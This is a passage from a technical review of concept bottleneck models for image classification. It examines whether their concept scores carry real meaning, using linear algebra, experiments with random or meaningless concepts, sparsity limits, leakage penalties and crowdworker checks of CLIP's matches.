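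With d or more random concepts, the concept directions span the whole space with probability one, leaving no remainder. For a classifier with many classes, the total error is the sum of the errors in the class totals.

The table applies the factor 1 − k/d to the five models that Oikarinen and colleagues published.

| Label-free CBM for | Concepts (k) | Backbone features (d) | 1 − k/d |
|---|---|---|---|
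| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 1,024 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 1,024 | 0.20 |
| CUB birds | 211 | 512 | 0.59 |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 2,048 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 2,048 | 0 |

For ImageNet and Places365, the same number of random concepts could exactly reproduce any linear classifier on the backbone features, if the label predictor were free to use all of them. For the bird dataset, the bound is 59% of λ_max‖w‖².

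The bound treats the features as if they varied as much in every direction as they do in the most variable one, so the real error is smaller when the variances differ. A class total can also be somewhat wrong without changing which class comes first. For both reasons, the 59% figure doesn't mean that a bird model with random concepts would get that share of its answers wrong.

The theorem covers directions chosen without regard to the classes, and fewer are enough if they are chosen with the classes in mind. Picking one of 200 species depends only on the differences between class scores, and 200 sets of weights have at most 199 independent differences. So 199 well-chosen directions could reproduce every prediction of a linear probe on the bird dataset, fewer than the 211 concepts in the Label-free model. Nobody chooses concepts this way on purpose, but a concept layer moves towards those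 directions if it learns to recognise species instead of features such as breasts and feet. Labels that depend on the class, like VLG-CBM's, could encourage this shift.

### Recovering the features from meaningless scores

Even without well-chosen directions, a model may need far fewer than d concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a network's features, though they consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers, lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, m. An existing theorem about random projections of smooth surfaces then applies. With probability 1 − p, the concept scores preserve all distances between points on the surface to within a fraction ε if the number of random concepts is on the order of

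m log(dVR / τε) log(1/p) / ε²

where V, R and 1/τ describe the surface's volume, regularity and curvature. The number grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d, so doubling the number of backbone features hardly changes it. The result gives a rate of growth without the constant in front, and preserving distances to within 10% already means dividing by 0.01. It therefore doesn't tell us how many concepts a particular backbone needs.

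If the scores preserve distances, a flexible enough non-linear label predictor can recover the features from them, but a linear one may not be able to. For example, a circle is a one-dimensional curve, but any single linear score gives the same value to pairs of points on opposite sides of it.

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore also give an explicit reconstruction for the case where the surface is flat. It has three assumptions:

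- The features are always a combination of m fixed directions, z = Us, where the columns of U are the directions and s holds the m amounts.
- The original classifier is linear up to its final softmax, so its class totals are W_g z.
- The concept scores are c = σ(Pz), where P is a random matrix with at least m rows and σ is a function that can be undone, such as tanh.

Undoing σ gives σ⁻¹(c) = PUs. With probability one, the columns of PU are independent, so a matrix (PU)⁺, known as the pseudoinverse, takes PUs back to s. Then

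z = U(PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c)

and applying W_g gives the original classifier's totals, exactly and for every image. If σ leaves the scores unchanged, the whole recovery is a single matrix, W_g U(PU)⁺, which an ordinary linear label predictor could learn. If σ is tanh, a linear predictor can't perform the recovery, because it would first have to undo the tanh.

For example, suppose three features always occur in the proportion 1 : 2 : 3, so that z = (s, 2s, 3s). A single random concept with weights 0.5, −1 and 2 gives the score 0.5s − 2s + 6s = 4.5s. Dividing by 4.5 recovers s, and therefore all three features. Srivastava and colleagues' factor for one concept and three features is still two thirds.

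Real features at best lie close to a flat subspace, so reconstructing them would leave some error. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite evidence that network features have few dimensions in common cases, but stress that there may be exceptions. If the features vary substantially in all d directions, recovering them fully takes about d concepts.

### Do linear models bypass their concepts?

Tapli and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same algebra, that a model with two linear layers "bypasses the concept bottleneck entirely" and behaves independently of the concept set. The two matrices do reduce to one, but neither claim follows from that.

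First, the image can affect the prediction only through the concept scores, since these models have no side channel. In the two-feature example, the robin total depends only on the two scores, and raising the "red breast" score by 1 raises the total by 1.5.

In practice, a linear bottleneck model can still differ from a linear probe. On ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, Tapli and colleagues' linear bottleneck model scored 87.96%, compared with 91.30% for the linear probe on the same backbone. The model had 4,751 concepts for 2,048 features, so some set of weights could probably have matched the probe exactly. Training didn't reach those weights, perhaps because of the penalty on large weights.

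If a model has enough concepts and its weights can be chosen freely, the concept names don't limit which linear classifier it can become. In experiments by Tapli and colleagues, a linear model worked nearly as well with meaningless strings as with real concepts.

### What limits the collapse

Having fewer concepts than features is one limit. With the single concept z₁ + z₂, the label predictor can only produce totals that weight both features equally. The closest it can get to z₁ + 2z₂ is 1.5z₁ + 1.5z₂. (This assumes, as does the next paragraph, that the two features are uncorrelated and have a variance of one.)

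A sparse label predictor has a similar effect even when the concept list is long. Suppose the predictor may use only one of the two concepts to estimate the robin total. With z₁ + z₂, the best weight is 1.5, and the error has 10% of the target's variance. With z₁ − z₂, the best weight is −0.5, and the error has 90% of the variance. The choice of concept now matters a great deal, though it made no difference when both weights were free. For this reason, Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at the same low number of effective concepts. They found that accuracy with random concepts drops quickly as that number falls.

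They prefer sparsity to a shorter list, because a short list shared by all classes may leave out important concepts. But sparsity doesn't always favour concepts that measure what their names describe. If the "red breast" score equalled z₁ + 2z₂, a single weight would reproduce the robin total exactly. The most efficient concept for a sparse label predictor is one whose score identifies a class instead of the named feature. A low number of effective concepts is therefore better protection against arbitrary directions than against concepts that encode the classes.

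LaBo's softmax makes every weight positive, but the model can still make the same predictions as one with negative weights, such as the −0.5 in the example. Yang and colleagues' model predicts the class with the highest total, so the prediction stays the same if every class's weight on a concept increases by the same amount, or if all the weights shrink by the same factor. In the table, a rival class has weights of zero, so robin should win whenever z₁ + 2z₂ is positive. Subtracting each column's average from the upper two rows, halving the result and adding 0.5 gives the lower two rows.

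| | Weight on z₁ + z₂ | Weight on z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Robin, free weights | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rival, free weights | 0 | 0 |
| Robin, positive weights | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Rival, positive weights | 0.125 | 0.625 |

With the positive weights, robin leads by 0.75(z₁ + z₂) − 0.25(z₁ − z₂) = 0.5z₁ + z₂. This is half of z₁ + 2z₂, so robin wins on the same images. The second concept adds to robin's total but adds more to the rival's, so it still reduces robin's lead.

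Each concept's weights add up to one across the classes, as in the formula in Yang and colleagues' paper. If each class's weights had to add up to one across the concepts instead, as the paper's text describes, the same method would need more concepts than features, so that the sums could be adjusted without changing the predictions. LaBo's ImageNet model easily meets this condition, with 50,000 concepts for CLIP vectors of 768 numbers. The softmax doesn't stop the model from matching a linear probe, but it can affect which weights training finds, because smaller weights make the model less confident and the training loss penalises that.

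### Adding a non-linear step

Tapli and colleagues' remedy is to make the concept layer non-linear. Their abstract describes the extra step as sitting between the concept scores and the classifier, but the method they describe puts it inside the concept layer, which becomes two linear layers with a ReLU between them. With B and A for the weights of these layers,

h = ReLU(Bz),  c = Ah,  class totals = W_F c + b = (W_F A)h + b

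The total is no longer a linear function of the backbone features. But A and W_F are still adjacent, so they reduce to one matrix, and the points above about z now apply to the hidden units h. If there are at least as many concepts as hidden units, and the rows of A are varied enough, the label predictor can reproduce any linear classifier on h, whatever the concepts are called.

The ReLU doesn't have to lose any information about z either. If one hidden unit computes ReLU(t) and another computes ReLU(−t), subtracting the second from the first gives t. For example, t = −2 gives 0 − 2 = −2. With enough hidden units, the non-linear model can therefore compute any function the linear one can.

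The non-linear model was less accurate, however, with 82.27% on ImageNet100 compared with 87.96%. This is probably because the concept layer learns only to match a vision-language model's scores for the concepts on the list, so information about the classes that doesn't help with this can disappear from h. When Tapli and colleagues swapped in an irrelevant list, the non-linear model lost about 25 percentage points. Its accuracy therefore depends on the concepts, which makes the problem harder to exploit, but nothing in the design ensures that a score contains only information about the concept it is named after. Researchers found leakage in the original models of Koh and colleagues, which also had non-linear concept layers.

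To recover accuracy, Tapli and colleagues also trained the label predictor to imitate a linear probe, a technique called distillation. This raised the non-linear model's accuracy to 85.56%. But distillation also trains the label predictor to use anything in the scores that helps it imitate the probe, whether or not the concept names cover it. The researchers say the distilled models need further checks for leakage.

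*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) instead uses a non-linear label predictor made of gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The aim is to use fewer concepts and make the model more robust to leakage. The non-linearity alone could increase leakage, since a flexible predictor can extract information from the scores that a linear one can't, so any protection would have to come from using fewer concepts.

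### Why predicting a concept isn't enough

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which has the same gap whether or not the layers are linear. Their argument uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Let c_j be the score for concept j and c*_j the correct label. Because the model computes the score from the image x, the information in the score splits into two parts:

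I(c_j; x) = I(c_j; c*_j) + I(c_j; x | c*_j)

The term I(c_j; c*_j) measures the information the score contains about the concept. The term I(c_j; x | c*_j) measures the information it contains about the image once we know whether the concept is present. Training a unit to predict its concept increases the first term, but nothing in the objective reduces the second. A score could encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly.

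In the earlier example, "red breast" scores 0.90 for every robin and 0.95 for every bullfinch. In a set with equal numbers of the two birds, the label is always "yes", so it gives no information about the species. The score always identifies the species, so I(c_j; x | c*_j) is one bit.

The remedy, Minimal CBM, adds a penalty on this extra information. The exact quantity is too hard to compute, so Almudévar and colleagues use a second predictor that works backwards, from the correct label to the score. If the label alone is enough to predict the score, the score can't contain anything else about the image. For yes-or-no concepts the prediction is fixed at t_j = 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and the model minimises

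L_Y + β L_C + γ Σ_j (c_j − t_j)² / 2

where L_Y and L_C are the usual class and concept losses, and β and γ set how much the other terms count. Here c_j is the raw score, before any conversion to a probability. During training, the model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of one to each score.

Suppose robins score 3.4 for "red breast" and bullfinches 2.6. Both scores are clearly "yes", so the concept loss is low for both and does nothing to close the gap. The new penalty is 0.08 for each bird, because each score is 0.4 away from the target of 3.0. Without noise, even a gap of 0.001 would be enough to tell the species apart, but someone who saw one noisy score could guess the species correctly only about 66% of the time, even with the current gap of 0.8.

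The fixed targets also simplify interventions. To mark a concept as present in a Minimal CBM, a person sets its score to 3. In an ordinary model, the person has to choose a number, usually the 95th percentile of the concept's scores in the training data, and that number may carry other information too.

In one experiment with computer-drawn scenes, models had to identify an object's shape, one of four, using concepts that covered only its colour and size. An ordinary concept bottleneck model with joint training predicted both the concepts and the shape with 100% accuracy, although colour and size provide almost no information about shape. With the strongest penalty, concept accuracy stayed at 100% but shape accuracy fell to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the CUB birds, where the concepts provide much more information about the class, the strongest penalty lowered class accuracy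 from 77.6% to 73.5% and concept accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%.

Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM don't use joint training, so the class loss can't add extra information to their concept scores. The scores can still leak information about the class, because the backbone features already contain plenty of it and a linear concept layer passes much of it on. Small leaks also add up over many concepts. Identifying one of a thousand classes takes about 10 bits, and 4,505 concepts that each leak a hundredth of a bit could together leak up to 45 bits.

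Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information remains difficult on varied images, and that someone has to choose γ. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes a similar approach but penalises I(x; c), all the information that the scores contain about the image, while preserving what they contain about the class. It reports less leakage and higher class accuracy. This penalty is less targeted because it also applies to legitimate information about the concepts. The objective also rewards keeping information about the class, even if that information has leaked.

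Minimal CBM also depends on the labels that set its targets. With surrogate labels that depend on the class, like VLG-CBM's, the target for "red breast" could be 3 for a robin with a visible red breast and −3 for every bullfinch. A score that matched these targets would incur no penalty but would still separate the two species.

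## Experiments that replace the concepts with meaningless ones

The algebra implies that a linear bottleneck model with enough concepts can classify well whatever those concepts are. Several groups have tested this by replacing a model's concepts with nonsense, retraining it and comparing the accuracy. If a model built on concepts like "foot loud" classifies birds as well as one built on concepts like "red breast", the second model's accuracy is not evidence that it uses red breasts to identify birds.

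Some researchers replace only the phrases and have CLIP or a similar model score images against the new ones. Others use no words and fill the concept layer with random numbers. Replacing only the phrases is the milder change, because CLIP's score for a nonsense phrase still depends on something in the image.

Replacing the concepts with meaningless ones produces a new model, so it can't show that the original model didn't use its concepts. If the new model is accurate, that shows only that good accuracy is possible without meaningful concepts. Similarly, if one birdwatcher identifies species by plumage and another is equally accurate using song, the second birdwatcher's success doesn't show that the first ignores plumage. Finding out whether a particular "red breast" score depends on the bird's breast requires examining that score.

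A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous. It shows that the choice of concepts mattered, but the original scores may have helped by identifying the class rather than by measuring what the concepts' names describe.

### Random phrases on bird photographs

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3's attributes with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. They scored photographs for each phrase with ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP whose vectors contain 512 numbers, and trained a linear label predictor on the scores. On the CUB bird dataset, 512 random phrases did about as well as 512 attributes from GPT-3, and halving the number of random phrases lowered accuracy only slightly. With 64 concepts, the random phrases did much worse than GPT-3's attributes.

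They repeated the comparison on other datasets with 512 concepts and with only four.

| Dataset | 4 random phrases | 4 GPT-3 attributes | 512 random phrases | 512 GPT-3 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 2.42% | 12.98% | 64.79% | 67.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.26% | 60.30% | 92.81% | 93.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17% | 16.13% | 77.40% | 77.55% |
| Cars | 5.06% | 13.41% | 75.09% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet animals | 3.78% | 8.81% | 75.12% | 75.75% |

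With 512 concepts, GPT-3's attributes score nearly three points higher than the random phrases on the bird dataset. The random phrases score very slightly higher on a food dataset, and GPT-3's attributes score higher by less than a point on all the others.

Yan, Wang and colleagues suggest that CLIP's vectors for random phrases are nearly at right angles to each other, so 512 of them preserve all the information in an image vector of 512 numbers. The researchers also tested concepts with nearly the same meaning, which they built from one to three random colours and the word "wings". These did worse than random phrases when there were many concepts, because similar phrases make poorer directions. They did better when there were few, evidently because a short list benefits from being related to birds.

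The results for short lists also depend on how the concepts were selected, not just on what they mean. Yan, Wang and colleagues developed a search that uses the class labels to pick attributes. It learns a few vectors that separate the classes well, then takes the GPT-3 attribute closest to each. With eight concepts, this search reached 31.7% on the birds, while a uniform sample from the same GPT-3 attributes reached 7.0%. The four GPT-3 attributes in the table scored 13.0%, more than the eight sampled ones, so they probably came from the search too. The random phrases had no such advantage, so a fairer comparison would run the same search on a large pool of nonsense phrases.

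Changing the prompt gives better evidence that the concepts' content matters. When the researchers asked GPT-3 for "useless" visual features instead of useful ones, accuracy with eight concepts fell from 31.7% to 19.6%.

### Random text without any training

In those experiments, a trained label predictor could use any information the scores contained. Menon and Vondrick's classification by description has no label predictor to train. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether the method needs real descriptions by replacing GPT-3's with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m". They kept the class name at the start of each text and averaged CLIP's scores over 30 texts per class. The table gives the average accuracy over eight datasets.

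| What follows the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| The same random sample of GPT-3's descriptions for every class | 58.16% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different class | 55.03% |

With a larger version of CLIP, GPT-3's descriptions were slightly ahead of the random text, at 69.14% to 68.95%.

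Roth and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to averaging. CLIP's vector for a class name changes with the words around it, and an average over many wordings is less sensitive to any one of them. They also tried using only the best-matching description for each class, which should help if CLIP recognises the described features. Over 11 datasets, this scored 54.7%, compared with 55.0% for class names alone and 56.1% for averaging.

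Every text in this experiment contains the class name, which supplies most of the information, whereas LaBo removes class names from its concepts. Feature recovery, which explains the results of trained models, doesn't explain this one. The result therefore undermines accuracy gains as evidence for classification by description, but it is little evidence about bottleneck models.

Giving each class another class's descriptions lowered CLIP's accuracy below its accuracy with class names alone, so the content of the descriptions had some effect. The effect varied by dataset. Accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.6% on satellite images but stayed at 52.5% on the CUB birds.

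GPT-3's descriptions also changed more individual predictions than the random text did, correcting some and making others wrong. When Roth and colleagues combined random text with a broad category, such as "food", the average accuracy was 59.47%, and adding GPT-3's descriptions raised it to 60.21%. The descriptions seem to help, but less than the original results suggested. Menon and Vondrick reported a gain of 4.5 points on ImageNet with a small version of CLIP. Roth and colleagues used a stronger baseline, which puts "A photo of a" before the class name, and the gain shrank to 1.1 points.

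### Random strings, Roman law and random directions

Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with irrelevant ones in models in the style of Label-free CBM, using ImageNet100. One list contained 2,500 strings of random letters, such as "psybxtfoxqxlw". The other contained words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio". SAIL, a vision-language model, scored each training image against each entry, and a concept layer learned to predict those scores from the 2,048 features of an image network.

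Linear models passed 85% accuracy with either list, compared with 87.96% for the concepts from GPT-3. We would expect this for the random strings from the theorem on random concepts, because they outnumber the backbone features. We therefore can't infer from this experiment how a linear model would do with a short list of irrelevant concepts.

The non-linear model's results varied more from run to run with the random strings. Its accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points but was still about 57%, compared with 1% for guessing. SAIL's scores for meaningless strings must therefore carry a lot of information about the class that the ReLU doesn't remove.

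Tapli and colleagues argue that comparing relevant and irrelevant lists should become standard. Some later work makes this comparison. *Concept Flow Models* (2026), which arranges concepts in a hierarchy, uses phrases assembled from a public list of English words as its baseline.

For CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues filled the concept layer with random numbers from a normal distribution instead of using words, and scaled each concept's weights to the same length. They then froze that layer and trained only a linear label predictor. They compared the result with post-hoc models built from annotated example images, and with Label-free and VLG-CBM models whose concepts came from sources such as ConceptNet and GPT-3.5. With equal numbers of concepts, the models with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with random directions. The researchers report the same pattern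 on the CUB birds, on CIFAR-10 and on Elements, a set of computer-drawn shapes.

They also tested feature recovery directly by training a linear decoder to rebuild the backbone features from the random scores. As the number of random concepts grew, the decoder's error fell and class accuracy approached that of a model without a bottleneck. This supports the explanation that the label predictor does well because the random scores preserve the features.

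### Accuracy with five concepts per class

The label predictor in that experiment had a penalty that encouraged sparse weights, but no fixed limit on how many it could use. Srivastava and colleagues set such a limit by fixing the number of effective concepts (NEC). With C classes, k concepts and a matrix W_F of label predictor weights,

NEC(W_F) = (1/C) Σ_{i=1…C} Σ_{j=1…k} 1[(W_F)_ij ≠ 0]

where 1[…] equals one if the condition inside it holds and zero otherwise. In the earlier example with three concepts, robin had three non-zero weights and duck had two, so the NEC is 2.5. Because NEC is an average, individual classes can exceed it. In VLG-CBM models with an NEC of five, most classes use about five concepts and a few use more.

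Srivastava and colleagues chose an NEC of 5 so that a person could check every concept behind a decision. They also report the average accuracy over six NEC levels from 5 to 30, to show how much a model gains from using more concepts. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5 for different backbones. "Attribute search" is the method of Yan, Wang and colleagues. Like LaBo, it requires CLIP.

| | ImageNet, CLIP backbone | ImageNet, backbone trained on ImageNet | Birds, CLIP backbone | Birds, backbone trained on birds |
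|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 18.04% | 41.49% | 25.37% | 68.91% |
| Attribute search | 3.77% | not applicable | 3.63% | not applicable |
| LaBo | 24.27% | not applicable | 41.97% | not applicable |
| Label-free CBM | 52.88% | 60.30% | 31.35% | 53.51% |
| VLG-CBM | 59.74% | 73.15% | 60.38% | 75.79% |

The limit works as intended in the first column. The random layer has 4,096 directions for CLIP's 1,024 features, more than enough to reproduce any linear probe if the label predictor could use them all. With five per class, the random layer reaches only 18.04%. Its average over the six levels is 39.63%, so it gains a lot from extra concepts. VLG-CBM gains much less, with 59.74% at an NEC of five and an average of 62.70%.

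LaBo does only about six points better than random directions on ImageNet. Srivastava and colleagues modified LaBo for this test, replacing its softmax weights with a sparse label predictor to control the NEC. The result still suggests that much of LaBo's accuracy on large datasets comes from the number of concepts it uses.

The attribute search does worse than random directions because it uses a dense label predictor, which has little to do with what its concepts mean. A dense predictor connects every class to every concept, so an NEC of five leaves the attribute search with five concepts for all thousand ImageNet classes. A sparse model can use a different five for each class, up to 5,000 in total. Srivastava and colleagues regard this as a weakness of dense label predictors. Models with the same NEC can therefore have very different amounts of information available.

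### When random concepts do better than real ones

On the bird dataset, with a backbone trained on birds, random directions reach 68.91% accuracy with only five concepts per class. This is 15 points above Label-free CBM, seven below VLG-CBM, and about nine-tenths of the original network's 76.70%. Averaged over the six levels, random directions reach 73.44%, compared with 69.11% for Label-free CBM.

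This is likely because this backbone's features already separate the species, so any random direction gives all the robins nearly the same score and different species different scores.

The random layer has 512 directions. If each of the 200 species is equally likely to have the highest or lowest average score on any direction, a given species will on average score highest on about 2.6 of them (512/200) and lowest on another 2.6. The label predictor can therefore use about five directions on which robins stand out, even if none of them corresponds to a red breast or a grey back. With CLIP's features, which group the birds less neatly by species, random directions reach only 25.37%.

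Srivastava and colleagues call accuracy at an NEC of five a good measure of the semantic information in a concept layer. By that measure, random numbers contain more semantic information than Label-free CBM's concepts on the bird-trained backbone. More plausibly, Label-free CBM loses accuracy because its concept layer is trained to match CLIP's scores, and CLIP separates bird species less well than this backbone does. Accuracy at a low NEC can therefore be higher for a meaningless layer than for one trained to match its concepts.

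VLG-CBM's lead over random directions also depends on the backbone. On the bird images, the lead is 35 points with CLIP but only seven with the bird-trained network, although VLG-CBM's accuracy is much higher with the bird-trained network. Accuracy at a fixed NEC is therefore hard to interpret without a random baseline on the same backbone.

Part of that seven-point lead may come from labels that depend on the class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* tested a version of VLG-CBM that searches every image for every concept. Under a similar limit, it scored 69.1% on the birds, almost the same as the 68.91% for random directions. Without class information in its labels, VLG-CBM may therefore have little or no advantage over random directions on this backbone.

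The same paper also describes a test that keeps VLG-CBM's original procedure and changes only the concept names. The researchers replaced each bird concept with "bird" and a random word, such as "bird pizza". They included "bird" to make the object detector more likely to find a match. Each species kept the same number of concepts, and the detector still searched each image only for the concepts listed for that image's species.

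If "bird pizza" is only on the robin's list and the detector draws a box around most birds, the concept layer learns to recognise robins, as with "red breast" in the earlier example. In the paper's examples, the retrained model identifies the species correctly using only one or two such concepts. We can't tell from individual examples how often this happens, but a limit of five concepts per class can't prevent it.

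NEC is therefore a useful safeguard against arbitrary directions, but a much weaker one when the backbone has already learned the classes.

### Scoring a concept list before training

All of these experiments require training a second model. Tapli and colleagues propose a way to judge a list of concepts before training, using only a vision-language model's scores. They assume that a relevant list produces a few strong matches for each image, while an irrelevant one produces many matches of similar strength. They measure this with entropy, calculated over concepts for each image. LaBo also uses entropy to choose its phrases, but calculates it over classes for each concept.

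The calculation has four steps.

1. Score an image for every concept on the list, and standardise the scores using the mean and standard deviation from the training data.
2. Keep the 100 highest scores, so that lists of different lengths are easier to compare.
3. Turn them into shares that add up to one with a softmax, p_k = exp(c_k) / Σ_j exp(c_j).
4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, and average it over all images.

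Lower values are better. If all 100 scores were equal, H would be log 100, or about 4.61. Another version averages the scores within each class before the second step, to measure whether the concepts are relevant to the classes and not just present in the images.

The table gives the results of the first version with SAIL and with CLIP. The relevant concepts for ImageNet100 and Places365 come from GPT-3, and those for CUB, the bird dataset, come from its human-chosen attributes.

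| Concept list | ImageNet100, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | Birds, SAIL | Birds, CLIP | Places365, SAIL | Places365, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.479 | 4.305 | 4.456 | 3.077 | 4.482 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.480 | 4.491 | 4.422 | 4.505 | 4.472 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 | 4.553 | 4.542 | 4.566 | 4.557 |

Raising e to the power of H gives the number of equally strong matches that would have the same entropy. With SAIL on ImageNet100, this number is about 39 for the relevant concepts, 90 for Roman law and 96 for the random strings. The three sets rank in the same order with SAIL when the 10 or 250 highest scores are used. The difference is smaller for the birds, at 74 for the human-chosen attributes and 89 for Roman law.

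With CLIP, the difference in entropy score between the relevant concepts and the Roman law terms nearly disappears on ImageNet100. It reverses on CUB and Places365, so legal terms score better than CUB's own bird attributes. Tapli and colleagues nevertheless describe a clear separation across all datasets and models, though they caution that no single threshold suits every vision-language model. Most of the methods so far build on CLIP's scores, and for them the entropy score could mainly help to catch random strings, which are easy to spot by reading the list.

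The researchers also tested whether they could use the score to remove bad concepts from a list of 75% bird attributes and 25% random words. They repeatedly deleted the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. Random words made up 17.9% of these deletions, compared with 13.7% when they deleted concepts at random. The 13.7% is puzzling, because random deletion from this list should pick random words about 25% of the time. If 25% is the right comparison, deleting by entropy removed real attributes more often than chance would.

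Even when the score separates the lists well, it measures only how concentrated the matches are, not whether the image shows the matched concepts. If a vision-language model matched "red breast" very strongly to every robin, including one seen from behind, the entropy would fall and the list would look better.

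## Checks of concept scores against true labels and human judgement

We can check whether a "red breast" score rises when the breast is red only by having people look at the images or by using images whose contents we already know.

### What people saw in CLIP's best matches

Yang and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge LaBo's concepts. Each question showed a phrase and 12 images, and the worker selected every image with a part or aspect that the phrase described. Ten of the images were under test. The other two were controls from other classes. The researchers chose the ten test images in two ways, which gave two measures:

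- *Factuality* uses ten images of the class that the concept is supposed to describe. It is the share of them that workers select, so it measures whether the phrase is true of the class.
- *Groundability* uses the ten images with the highest CLIP scores for the phrase. It measures whether people see the concept where CLIP's score says it is.

For each of 11 datasets, the researchers selected 20 classes and the five concepts with the largest weights for each class. Three workers judged each concept. The table gives the averages for LaBo and two altered versions of it.

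| | Factuality | Groundability |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 24.0% | 14.1% |
| Concepts drawn at random from GPT-3's candidates | 22.8% | 22.5% |
| Label predictor started from random weights | 14.1% | 20.2% |

People therefore accepted between one and two of CLIP's ten best matches for a typical LaBo concept. This is a poor result, because CLIP's scores should most often be right for the top ten images out of hundreds or thousands.

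LaBo's low groundability is partly due to the concept phrases themselves. Workers marked about 5% of them as not visual, 8% as nonsensical and 10% as containing words they didn't know. But even if all of these had a groundability of zero, the remaining concepts would average only about 18%.

The design may also have lowered the figures. The researchers discarded any answer that selected a control image, unless all three workers had done so, which removed 18% of answers. A phrase like "dark brown or black" can be true of a control image, so some of the discarded answers were probably honest. Picture quality also mattered. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are tiny, groundability was 5.7%, and workers marked "blue nose and tail" as not visual. Any two workers agreed about 70% of the time.

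Scores were much higher on ImageNet than on the other ten datasets, which average 21% for factuality and 12% for groundability. To produce the overall averages, the ImageNet scores must have been around 50% and 35%, so even there people rejected about two thirds of CLIP's best matches.

Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between factuality and groundability. LaBo's selection step favours specific and varied phrases, which are more informative to people about a class but harder for CLIP to match to images. Across the ten datasets other than ImageNet, selection lowered groundability on nine, but it raised factuality on only five and lowered it on the other five. On the human action dataset, groundability fell from 30% to 8% while factuality stayed at about 37%.

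### Giving every model the same concepts

Groundability falls both when a phrase is bad and when a good phrase gets the wrong score. The bird concepts that language models wrote for earlier methods include "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse", and no score for those could be correct. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* avoids bad phrases by giving every model the same human-chosen concepts, on datasets where people had already labelled them. The concepts were 112 bird attributes from CUB, 39 attributes such as "eyeglasses" from the celebrity photographs in CelebA, and 42 colours, sizes and shapes from the computer-drawn images in Shapes3d.

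The paper first checks the surrogate labels by their precision and recall, averaged over the concepts. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the true "yes" labels that the model finds. CLIP produces scores instead of yes-or-no labels, so the researchers trained a small classifier for each concept to convert the scores.

| Labelling model | Shapes3d: precision | Shapes3d: recall | CelebA: precision | CelebA: recall | Birds: precision | Birds: recall |
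|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

All three models did badly on Shapes3d, though words like "red" and "sphere" must have appeared many times in their training data. The researchers suspect that the rendered scenes look too different from the images the models were trained on.

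The figures for the birds are suspiciously good. In Srivastava and colleagues' check, 28% of "yes" labels disagreed with human annotation, which would put Grounding DINO's precision near 0.72 instead of 0.97. Information about the class could explain the difference, since VLG-CBM's labels depend on the species, the prompt for LLaVA includes the species, and CUB's cleaned labels are the same for every bird of a species.

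Debole and colleagues tested the trained concept layers on the same three datasets and on Derma, a set of skin lesion images in which the concepts are seven types of lesion and the classes are benign and malignant. The table shows the AUROC of the concept scores, for which guessing gives 0.5, and the F1 score for the class. The top row is an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on all the human labels.

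| | Shapes3d: concepts | Shapes3d: class | CelebA: concepts | CelebA: class | Lesions: concepts | Lesions: class | Birds: concepts | Birds: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| LaBo | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

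On CelebA, all three models trained without human labels predict a person's gender better than the model trained with them, although their concept scores are far worse. Label-free CBM identifies birds almost as well as the human-labelled model, but its concept scores rank photographs slightly worse than random guessing would. On skin lesions, VLG-CBM's concept scores are no better than guessing.

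VLG-CBM's score of 0.91 on the birds is the exception, but a layer that recognised only species could score just as high. On Shapes3d and CelebA, where concepts vary more within a class, VLG-CBM scored only 0.68 and 0.62.

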